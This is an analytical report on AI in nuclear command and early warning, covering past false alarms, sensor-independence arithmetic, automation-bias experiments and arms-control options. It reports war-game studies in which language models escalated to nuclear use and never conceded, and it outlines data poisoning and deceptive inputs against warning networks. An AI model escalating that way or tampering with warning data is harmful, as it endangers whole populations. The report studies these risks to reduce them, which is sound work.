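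On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which resembled the flames of rocket engines. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute retells the story in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). He thinks people rarely decide that the machines are wrong.

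Officers ended the two American alarms by checking independent data. They only had to ask the people running the satellites and radars, which were working, because the mistakes arose in the computers that handled the sensors' reports. Much of the AI that the experts discussed would do the same kind of work as those computers, combining and summarising reports before a commander sees them. Petrov had no second sensor to consult in time, so he relied on his idea of what a real attack would look like. This was a less reliable safeguard, since another officer might have reasoned differently.

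None of the three alarms involved AI. They show that false warnings happen for mundane reasons and that checks can catch them. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often the checks would fail, because a failure might have led to a war that no one survived to study.

### What a second sensor is worth

The satellite warning tool example showed that when attacks are very rare, most alarms are false even if the sensor is good. Another invented example shows how much a second sensor can help. Suppose the chance of an attack in a window of time is 1 in 10 million, and the first sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 window out of 100,000. In 10 billion windows, it would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so any one alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

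A second sensor of the same quality that fails for entirely unrelated reasons would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only one of the 100,000 false alarms, so an attack signaled by both sensors is almost certainly real. Confirmation from a second sensor that makes all the same errors as the first would add no evidence.

| Second sensor | Real attacks reported | False alarms reported | Chance that the attack is real |
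|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Fully independent | 980 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | 980 | about 1,000 | 49% |
| Repeats all of them | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |

The third row is worrying because a shared flaw behind just 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms reduces near-certainty to even odds. The five-power experts wanted a second source of information to compare with the AI, but this helps much less if both sources pass through the same software, or through two neural networks trained on the same data. In 1979 several command posts saw the same false attack, but their agreement confirmed nothing because they were all receiving the same bad data.

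The calculation also shows why it was so reassuring that the radars detected nothing. If the first sensor reports an attack and an independent one does not, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 10,000. All these figures depend on invented error rates, and the real ones are secret.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to estimate the probability of accidents in whole command systems, using a method from the civil nuclear industry. Engineers there draw an "event tree" of the ways one fault could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each branch. In nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the initial fault might be an AI system reporting a threat that does not exist. That report could lead to an accident only if backup systems failed to correct it and human operators failed to catch the error by checking the original data.

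Suppose that a false report of an attack appears once in ten years, that the backups miss 1 in 1,000 and that the operators miss 1 in 100 of the rest. The annual risk of a strike recommendation based on a false report is then one in a million. If the operators believe every report the backups let through, the risk is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Human behaviour matters most in this example, but Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak at estimating human and organisational failures. They also acknowledge that the discussion of AI's effects on nuclear risk is still "largely speculative".

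### How far people trust machines

In an unusually large experiment on automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. These included all five recognised nuclear powers, though in China and Russia they sampled only city dwellers.

The participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds to answer and could not see every feature clearly. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the original answer. The experiment randomly varied three things about the adviser:

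- whether it was an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing;
- whether its advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Their explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology. People who did badly in the practice rounds also switched more often.

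However, the well-tested human was the most persuasive adviser, and people preferred the algorithm only when both advisers were still in testing. This doesn't fit the simple claim that people trust machines more than each other. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because people are right to accept correct advice.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9 per cent. The advice was wrong only about half the time, so when it was wrong, it misled the cadets about 8 per cent of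 the time and the public about 18 per cent.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and had no reason to change it.

The cadets' better performance is encouraging, and training may explain it. But the cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar, which may also explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues accept that they have not proved the cause.

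Military accidents have killed people both when operators wrongly trusted automated systems and when they wrongly distrusted them. In two accidents in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to faulty automatic identification and a habit of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew overrode that identification under extreme stress.

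These cases differ greatly from a nuclear warning centre. Participants in the experiments could check the advice by looking at the picture, whereas a warning officer cannot see the missile. The experiments also tested only whether people accept a wrong answer, not whether they overlook a danger because the machine gives no alert, which is how a missed attack would happen.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors when a system is almost always right. Alarms may be an exception, because officers know that past warnings of a nuclear attack were false. Over-trust seems more likely with routine work, such as a language model's daily summaries of a rival's troop movements. After a thousand good summaries, few people would check the next one, and that summary could shape what a leader believes before any alarm sounds.

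### Language models in war games

The first widely discussed experiments on AI and escalation date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues had language models govern invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues ran a US-Chinese crisis game without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive than human experts.

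Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three much more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in a crisis. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

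Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no explicit deadline and 12 did. The results, as shares of each model's games, were:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
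| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

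GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models, but in games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won most of them. Payne suspects that its safety training had set a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit, but could not examine that training. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

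Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and the models deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and a rule of the game turned it into all-out war. Under this rule, a nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended. Real accidents could have the same effect, but the game's designer set these odds.

There are good reasons not to treat these rates as a forecast. The game rewards escalation, because the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and a side that gains enough wins. The rules count all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn, but a real attacker would have to expect retaliation from submarines. The models were also playing leaders, one of whom was described in the instructions as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios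 warned that an opportunity might not come again. A model that takes risks in such a role might still be cautious when summarizing intelligence.

More fundamentally, nobody plans to let a language model act as president. In a real command system, it would probably draft a briefing or compare options. Advisers could challenge its work, allies could object, and a leader could fear for real people. A game without advisers, allies or a human leader can't test whether they would catch a bad recommendation. They might also miss it, so their absence from the game is not evidence that a real system would be safe.

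A different test produced much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions in which they advised real countries. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers about escalation, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

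The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because a game gives each side many chances to use nuclear weapons and a single question gives only one. Still, the contrast suggests that the set-up strongly affects the result.

The finding on consistency is more useful for NC3. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Staff who consulted such a model twice could receive two different recommendations. Engineers can make the answers less random, but a consistent answer may still be wrong every time. Seven of the eight models also recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may be a reasonable reading of North Korean strategy or only a stereotype, and the study was not designed to determine which. A stereotype could distort an assessment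 of a rival's intentions.

### Whether speed leads to escalation

Participants in the dialogues worried more about the pace of a crisis than about aggressive chatbots. Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up military operations. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war with Iran, US Central Command used a system called Maven to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. However, this was conventional targeting, and the example does not show that speed made either side escalate.

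The claim that speed leads to escalation is plausible, but it is a judgement. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop of February 2025 feared that AI meant to give leaders more time might leave them with less, because faster analysis encourages faster decisions. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a second meeting, a year later, where one panellist argued that delay can be useful because people may find a reason not to attack while they wait for another government's reply.

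### Manipulated data

The two meetings brought together American specialists in AI and nuclear policy, about 30 in 2025 and more than 60 in 2026. The Future of Life Institute paid for both meetings and helped fund the five-power roundtables, so the participants' agreement with the five-power experts is not entirely independent evidence.

In 2025 they still considered the risk of data poisoning high and thought too little was known about how and when AI models fail. They noted that hackers can quickly get around the safeguards on supposedly secure models. The Federation of American Scientists' undated policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* explains how such attacks might affect early warning. An attacker could plant a hidden weakness by corrupting the training data or the code, or could later feed the finished system an input designed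 to fool it. The memo adds that such tampering could spread unnoticed in a large, opaque model.

AI researchers have shown that they can poison a network's training data and fool a finished network with misleading inputs, but it is much less certain whether an enemy could do either to a nuclear system. An enemy would need access to data from a rival's satellites, or to the contractors who handle it, to poison a missile-warning network. Fooling the finished network would require creating a misleading heat source that the satellite could detect from orbit.

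The type of attack may also depend on the attacker's motive. A state would have more reason to make the network overlook real missiles than to cause a false alarm, because it would not normally want its rival to think itself under nuclear attack. Testers would also find missed missiles the hardest failure to detect. A terrorist group or a third country might prefer a false alarm, but would probably have fewer means of causing one. The 1979 alarm shows that false data inside the system can be convincing even when nobody intended to deceive.

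AI can also help defend NC3 against cyberattacks. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear applications of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon for now, but that work on this defensive use is among the efforts still progressing.

Another American meeting examined early warning through imagined futures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025 with more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. They worked through four hypothetical worlds:

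- an "AI stability zone";
- an AI arms race;
- stability under human control;
- "asymmetric instability".

In each scenario, the experts considered strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (revising attack plans as a crisis develops). The Institute for Security and Technology warns against treating the scenarios as fact. An exercise like this can reveal a danger planners had missed, but it can't measure how likely that danger is.

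Participants in the federation's second meeting were more specific about what governments should measure. The Federation of American Scientists report of 2026 recommends testing AI in nuclear systems for false alarms, deliberate manipulation and declining accuracy as conditions change. It also recommends testing the people and the software together. Participants noted that AI models can be "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. A model that performs well on routine launches may therefore not cope with a deceptive attack.

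### The case for AI in early warning

Some specialists think the dangers are smaller than the benefits, at least for early warning. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the US Joint Staff, wrote a background paper for the 2026 meeting. Long points out that American missile warning already relies on highly automated processing of infrared and radar data. AI could compare new signals with records of past launches and quickly add intelligence about whether the enemy's forces were ready to attack. Long considers the added risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the existing risk.

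The three false alarms partly support this argument. A program trained on many examples of reflected sunlight might have recognised the reflection that set off the Soviet satellite alarm in 1983. Simpler measures could have dealt with the two American alarms. An ordinary error check on the messages could have caught the faulty chip in 1980, and keeping data for training exercises off the live system would have prevented the alarm of 1979.

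Intelligence about enemy readiness could be at least as valuable as another sensor. In the earlier calculation, an alarm was probably false mainly because an attack was so unlikely to begin with. Good evidence that the enemy's forces were at rest would make an attack less likely still. But interpreting readiness with software partly involves judging intentions. In another background paper, for the 2025 meeting, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists listed this among the uses that might look minor but could affect a leader's decision. If the software wrongly indicated that the enemy was preparing to strike, a leader would be more likely to believe a false alarm.

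Long's comparison is also a judgement, since Long gives no error rates for the current system or for one with AI. Participants at the 2025 meeting agreed that AI suits tasks with clear measures of success, plenty of real data and time for people to check the result. Early warning meets only some of these conditions. It has ample real data on single launches but none on a large nuclear attack, and people have very little time to check the result.

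AI could plausibly give leaders more time to decide by processing satellite and radar data faster, as the Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges. But participants in 2025 noted that nobody had properly compared this with other ways of gaining time, such as changing nuclear doctrine. Faster processing might save a minute or two of a missile's half-hour flight, while a government with a policy of never launching on warning would not need to decide before the missiles landed.

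## Which control measures could work without a treaty

A government could unilaterally give up launching on warning. Most of the measures that the experts proposed also require a rival's cooperation, such as believing a promise, answering a call or refraining from interfering with a computer network. No treaty on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is in sight, so these measures would have to be voluntary for now.

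Three questions help in judging whether a control measure could work without a treaty: what exactly does a state promise, could a rival check that it keeps the promise, and does the measure help if only one side complies? The third question matters most where checking is impossible, because each state then has to allow for the chance that the other is cheating.

A safety measure can greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken launch even if only one side adopts it. Suppose each of two rivals has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, so that their combined risk is about 2 in 10,000. If one makes its own system ten times safer and the other does nothing, the combined risk falls to about 1.1 in 10,000, a 45 per cent reduction that benefits people in both countries. Promises to give up a military advantage are different, because a state that keeps such a promise while its rival does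 not may be worse off.

### Why software is hard to verify

To verify a limit on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, an inspector would have to confirm that the program they are shown is the approved one, that the same program processes the satellite data, and that no other program influences the leader's briefing.

Cryptography can help to identify the program. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could record the string for the approved version and compare it on the next visit. But a match shows only that this copy is unchanged, not which computer receives the satellite data. Ruling out other programs would be harder still, because the inspector would have to search the intelligence agencies that contribute to the briefing, and no government is likely to give a rival that much access to its command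 system.

Kahl's reply to Sisson describes a "double-distinguishability problem" that makes this worse. Outsiders cannot tell military AI from civilian AI, or a drone with AI from one without it. Research on past arms control suggests that overlap with civilian uses alone makes a technology hard to limit. Inspectors who visited only military bases would miss a hacking tool on a civilian network, and on the bases they would have to examine the software inside each drone. A wider search would expose more secrets, and Kahl expects that fear of espionage could keep one or both governments from agreeing.

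For missile warning, the civilian half of the problem is probably minor because few companies run missile-warning satellites, but the military half is severe. Nobody outside a warning centre can see whether it uses a neural network, and the centre is one of the last places a government would open to foreigners. The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment notes that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons.

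Events outside the command centre are much easier to check. A state can compare a rival's announcement of an exercise with its own satellite images, and it knows whether anyone answered the hotline.

### What human control would require

By mid-2026 all five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed human control in some form, though never in a joint statement by all five. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects most of the texts. In 2022 Britain and France joined an American commitment to human control that also covers "informing" the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's 2024 statement with the United States does not cover that step. Russia reported in May 2026 that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role", wording that would still allow nearly everything else to be automated.

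A joint declaration by the five governments would add little if it used only the words they all accept. To be useful, it would also have to cover what leaders are told. Shanahan (2026) suggested again in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* that AI's influence on what commanders believe may be more dangerous than giving it direct authority over the weapons.

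Nikita Gryazin proposes a minimum standard in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). Decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the time and authority to disregard it. Each condition would require changes inside a command system.

Labels could show a leader which assessments came from AI, much as Shanahan had proposed for generative AI. It would be better to mark the particular conclusions that depend on AI, and state whether people reached any of them by other means, than to label the whole briefing. A label on the whole briefing would soon be useless because AI would have contributed to every briefing.

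Challenging the assessment is mostly a job for staff, since few leaders would know what to ask about a neural network. Someone on the call should be able to explain what data the system used, how it has performed in similar cases and what the other sensors have detected. That person needs access to the original data and should probably not work for the office that runs the system.

Time is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a leader has seven minutes, the briefing takes two, and a specialist needs four to retrieve the sensor data and compare them with the system's conclusion. That leaves one minute for the decision. The shorter missile flight times in South Asia might leave none. Gryazin favours taking weapons off alert, so that nobody could carry out a launch order within minutes. That would probably strengthen human control more than any software change, but the nuclear powers have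 resisted it for decades.

The US president already has the authority to disregard a warning, but officers lower down may have it formally and not in practice. An officer who rejects a true warning will be blamed for a catastrophe, while one who passes on a false warning can say that the computer reported it. Petrov correctly judged a warning to be false in 1983, and by his own account his superiors then reprimanded him for not filling in the log. Rules on human control would have to protect officers who reject a machine's assessment for good reasons, even if they turn out to be wrong.

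Kimball would add two limits on equipment. The first, which the Future of Life Institute also wants, is to physically disconnect warning algorithms from launch authority. The second is to bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, because a president with full control of the decision could still be choosing from a list written by a machine.

A rival could verify very little of this. A government could publish its labelling rules or describe its drills, but outsiders would have to trust the account. Compliance by one country would still help, because a leader who correctly rejects a false warning spares both countries a nuclear exchange.

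Su and colleagues report that some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to a promise of human control because they worry it may legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also report that the United States dropped the principle from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support. The worry is understandable, but governments could address it by adding a sentence that says the promise does not make nuclear use acceptable.

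### A ban on neural networks

The five-power summary published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy would exclude neural networks from all military systems. In 2023 Saltini had made a narrower proposal for a moratorium on adding them to critical NC3 systems, ideally observed by all nine nuclear-armed states. The moratorium would last until the networks became much more reliable and easier to interpret, or until states had agreed on strict criteria for using them.

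The scope of Saltini's promise depends on which systems count as critical. Missile detection obviously would count. A language model that summarises intelligence for another agency might not, although its summary could end up in the president's briefing. The five-power version leaves no such gap, but it would require militaries to remove software they already use. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission.

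A total ban would also prohibit some useful and fairly harmless software. Scharre and Depp report continuing work on AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will need repair) among the possible benefits. Neither use involves warning leaders of a missile attack. A ban limited to attack warning and decision support would allow both and still cover the uses that worried the experts most.

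Saltini's precedent is the American moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1992, which Saltini says made it easier for the United States to support a test-ban treaty. However, there is no instrument for detecting a neural network that is comparable to the seismometer, which can detect a sizeable nuclear explosion on the other side of the world. Seismometers allowed the United States to stop testing and expect to notice if Russia did not.

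Whether a state benefits from complying alone depends on a technical dispute. If Saltini is right that the networks are unreliable, a state that keeps them out of its warning system protects itself and has no reason to wait for its rivals. If Long is right that they add only a modest risk of false alarms, that state gives up better warning for little in return. Verification would not settle the dispute, and a government that rejects Saltini's argument would be unlikely to join a moratorium even if inspectors could enforce it.

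Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss would like the United States and China to take this up. Thresholds based on what a system can do might stay useful for longer than a ban on one type of software, but someone would still have to measure the abilities of a secret system.

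### A pledge not to interfere

Kahl's proposed pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3 is short and leaves much unspecified. The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group suggested a more detailed text. The parties would not use AI to disrupt one another's nuclear capabilities or gain unauthorised access to them. They also would not create poisoned datasets or launch cyberattacks on NC3 or crisis communication channels.

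This wording closes two gaps in Kahl's version because it appears to cover spying and applies to human hackers. These additions make the promise clearer, but they would also deprive intelligence agencies of a way to find out whether a rival is preparing to attack.

This pledge is somewhat easier to check than a ban on neural networks, because a violation takes place in the victim's own network, where the victim may discover it. But a search can miss a skilled intruder, and even if the victim finds an intrusion, the attacker may have disguised its origin.

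Third parties also complicate such a pledge. Su and colleagues point out that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. An American-Russian pledge would not have bound Ukraine, and Russia might well have suspected American help. Su and colleagues also think that allies who doubt American protection, such as Japan, may want their own means of disrupting an enemy's nuclear command. The pledge would be stronger if each side also promised not to help others do what it had promised not to do itself, but that would be even harder to verify.

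If only one state keeps a pledge not to interfere with nuclear command systems, its rival has less reason to fear losing control of its own missiles, which makes a panicked launch less likely. But the state that keeps the pledge is still exposed to interference, and its military would be most reluctant to accept that during a war, when the pledge would matter most.

### Testing methods and exercises

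Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a reason to think governments could exchange testing methods, as Kahl suggested, without sharing code. Much military AI has commercial origins, so some standards and testing practices are already public, and governments can refer to them without revealing a classified programme.

If governments published their procedures for testing warning software, outsiders could not tell whether testers had followed them. A state would still benefit from sharing good methods if they helped a rival find faults in its own warning software, even if the rival shared nothing in return. A very detailed procedure might also reveal what the testers do not look for, so governments would probably publish only the more general parts.

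Gryazin's model for exercises is the Vienna Document, a European agreement from the end of the Cold War under which states exchange military information and announce major exercises in advance. Its current version requires at least 42 days' notice of land exercises with 9,000 or more troops. Observers can roughly count troops, but they would struggle to enforce a rule that applied only to drones using AI, because, as Kahl described, these resemble drones without it. Governments could instead set the threshold at a number of uncrewed aircraft or vessels, whatever software they run. Rivals could check much of that by satellite.

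Notification helps even if only one side does it, since a rival is less likely to mistake an announced exercise for an attack. It does little about exercises inside a warning centre, which satellites cannot see. It also cannot stop a state that has decided to fight. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the forces massing near its border. Russia did not answer, which was itself a warning sign, and invaded later that month.

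### A crisis channel for AI incidents

Governments that set up a crisis channel promise to keep the line working, to answer it and to tell the truth. Test calls can check the first two promises. Gryazin wants regular tests and existing procedures extended to cover AI incidents and cyber disruption. The most useful measurement would be the time it takes to reach someone authorized to speak, since Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of 2023.

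The governments would also have to decide what counts as an incident. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is for "SI incidents", in the American wording that Lonergan quotes. SI stands for super intelligence, and a faulty missile warning might well not qualify.

Some messages are more believable than a bare claim of accident, although no test can show that a caller will be honest in a real crisis. An officer reporting a stray drone could give its position, its course and the minute its operators lost control, and the other side could compare these details with radar. The officer could also invite the other side to shoot the drone down, which an attacker would be reluctant to do. Procedures agreed in advance could specify what such a call should include.

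A state that receives a false missile warning is in a harder position. It can ask whether an attack is under way, but the other side will deny it in either case and has no drone to offer up. The call may still give radar a few minutes to confirm or contradict the satellites. Of the measures considered here, the channel depends most on both sides complying, because a call is of little use if the other side doesn't answer.

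### The case for voluntary measures

Lonergan recommends judging the new American-Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are meant to help rivals avoid misreading each other. The arrangements are voluntary, have no verification or enforcement, and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Those would be serious defects in an arms control agreement, but they matter less in a confidence-building measure.

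Some specialists doubt that governments can do more than this for now. Brookings warns against treating the American-Chinese AI talks as a negotiation over limits on models, and considers even an agreed set of red lines too ambitious for the next phase of the talks. Geiss thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic in the current climate. Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers. It adds that polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could prevent a treaty or obstruct one already signed.

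Gryazin does not regard voluntary measures as a substitute for a treaty. States could begin by exchanging their national principles on human control, announcing certain exercises and agreeing on procedures for AI incidents, while negotiating a treaty separately. This seems sensible, because negotiators would need much the same definitions and working contacts anyway.

### The case for a treaty

Voluntary promises are easy to abandon. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, considers "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate and wants national legislation and binding international rules. But the American record is mixed. The Biden administration's 2022 promise on human control survived the change of president, and the United States repeated it in its 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, while New START, which was legally binding, has expired.

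Two assemblies of Nobel laureates have publicly addressed the subject. One met in Chicago in July 2025, on the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test, and brought together about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) asked nuclear-armed states to ensure meaningful human control, allow more time for decisions and expand their secure communication lines. Because people are fallible too, it also asked that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, which would end the US president's sole authority to order their use. The participants did not propose a treaty on AI.

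A year later, a much larger group of more than 200 people met at the papal villas in Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). The group included religious leaders and specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also supports fail-safe reviews, a move away from launch on warning, and steps to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

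The word "reckless" is a problem because every government will say that its own use of AI is careful. The treaty's stated purpose is to maintain "meaningful human control", which American and Chinese experts define differently. Negotiators would probably have to replace both terms with a list of forbidden functions, such as issuing a launch order or choosing a target.

Signing a treaty would not make software easier to inspect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, recommends that military officials report regularly on their AI tools, along with independent audits. Officials could lie in the reports, but they would have to keep the lies consistent from year to year while foreign experts asked questions.

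Even without verification, a treaty would give a country's own lawyers, legislators and officers a stronger legal ground than a voluntary promise for objecting when a commander or contractor wanted to exceed the treaty's limits. This benefit would be largest in countries where such people can object safely, which limits its value when the parties include China and Russia.

### What publicity and privacy allow

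To attract attention, the laureates signed their declaration publicly in Chicago and, as Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) recounts, held a concert at which the Kronos Quartet and Allison Russell performed Bob Dylan's "A Hard Rain's a‑Gonna Fall". They asked scientists, civil society and religious communities to put pressure on leaders. Private meetings can't mobilize the public in this way, and they leave it with no text it can hold a government to.

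Public declarations like the one made in Rome go into less detail than private talks. The Rome declaration also covers job losses, self-improving AI, education and the elimination of nuclear weapons, and Gryazin considers the Chicago text more specific on human control and decision time. The experts who met privately in Geneva argued about which kinds of software a warning centre could use. A Russian or Chinese expert with doubts about a government system could hardly raise them at a press conference in Rome.

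Publicity seems best suited to simple promises that a government would be embarrassed to withdraw, such as keeping machines out of the launch decision. Hotline procedures and labels for AI assessments need advice from people who have worked in command centres, who are more likely to speak frankly in private.

| Measure | What a state promises | Could a rival check? | Does it help if only one side complies? |
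|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of human control | People decide on nuclear use; a stronger version also covers the information leaders receive | Hardly at all | Yes, if the state changes its procedures |
| Ban on neural networks | To keep them out of some or all nuclear systems | No | Yes, if they make warnings less reliable; otherwise it has a cost |
| No interference with NC3 | No AI-enabled disruption; a wider version covers all cyberattacks and possibly spying | Partly, if the victim finds the intruder | Somewhat, but the state that complies stays exposed |
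| Exchange of testing methods | To share principles and procedures, but not code | It can read the methods but not confirm their use | Yes, especially if the rival adopts them |
| Notification of exercises | To announce large exercises in advance | Largely, if the threshold is something satellites can count | Yes |
| Crisis channel for AI incidents | To keep a line open, answer it and be truthful | Test calls show whether it works, not whether callers are honest | Very little |
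| Binding treaty | Not yet defined beyond "reckless integration" | No better than for the same promise made voluntarily | Yes, where domestic law can restrain the government |

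## Whether the meetings influenced governments, and whether the venue mattered

Between 2022 and 2026, governments made several promises that resemble what the unofficial experts wanted. Most concern the human role in decisions to use force, or ways to talk about accidents. They set few limits on the software that warns of an attack or briefs a leader, which many of the experts had come to see as the harder problem. The resemblance could mean only that officials and experts were reading the same news, so the order of events matters in judging the experts' influence.

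### Promises and votes, 2022 to 2025

In August 2022, at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over every action critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. The five-power experts did not meet in Caen until September, but American and Chinese experts had already been discussing military AI for several years.

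China and Russia did not make the same promise. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to begin government talks on AI. A few days earlier the South China Morning Post had reported that the two leaders were about to rule out AI in drones and in the control of nuclear warheads, but neither government announced such a commitment.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. That quarrel and the mismatch between the delegations probably explain why no second round followed that year. A new American president then took office, and a trade war made AI a lower priority.

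Governments pursued the nuclear question separately. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western promise. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan quotes it. Their officials had still been unable to arrange another meeting.

Larger forums won less support over time. China endorsed the general call for responsible military AI issued at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. It attended the Seoul summit in September 2024 but did not endorse the text, which extended human control to the information behind a nuclear decision. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and China and the United States declined. The change of government in Washington probably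 explains the American refusal better than the declaration's wording does.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). About 115 states supported it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The United States had already made its own promise to maintain human control, so it presumably objected to the text or the forum rather than to human control itself.

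The P5 Process has produced no joint statement on automated nuclear command and control, although the coordinator's role has passed from Russia to China and then to Britain since 2024. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the Chinese, American and Russian presidents announced in November 2026 excludes Britain and France.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

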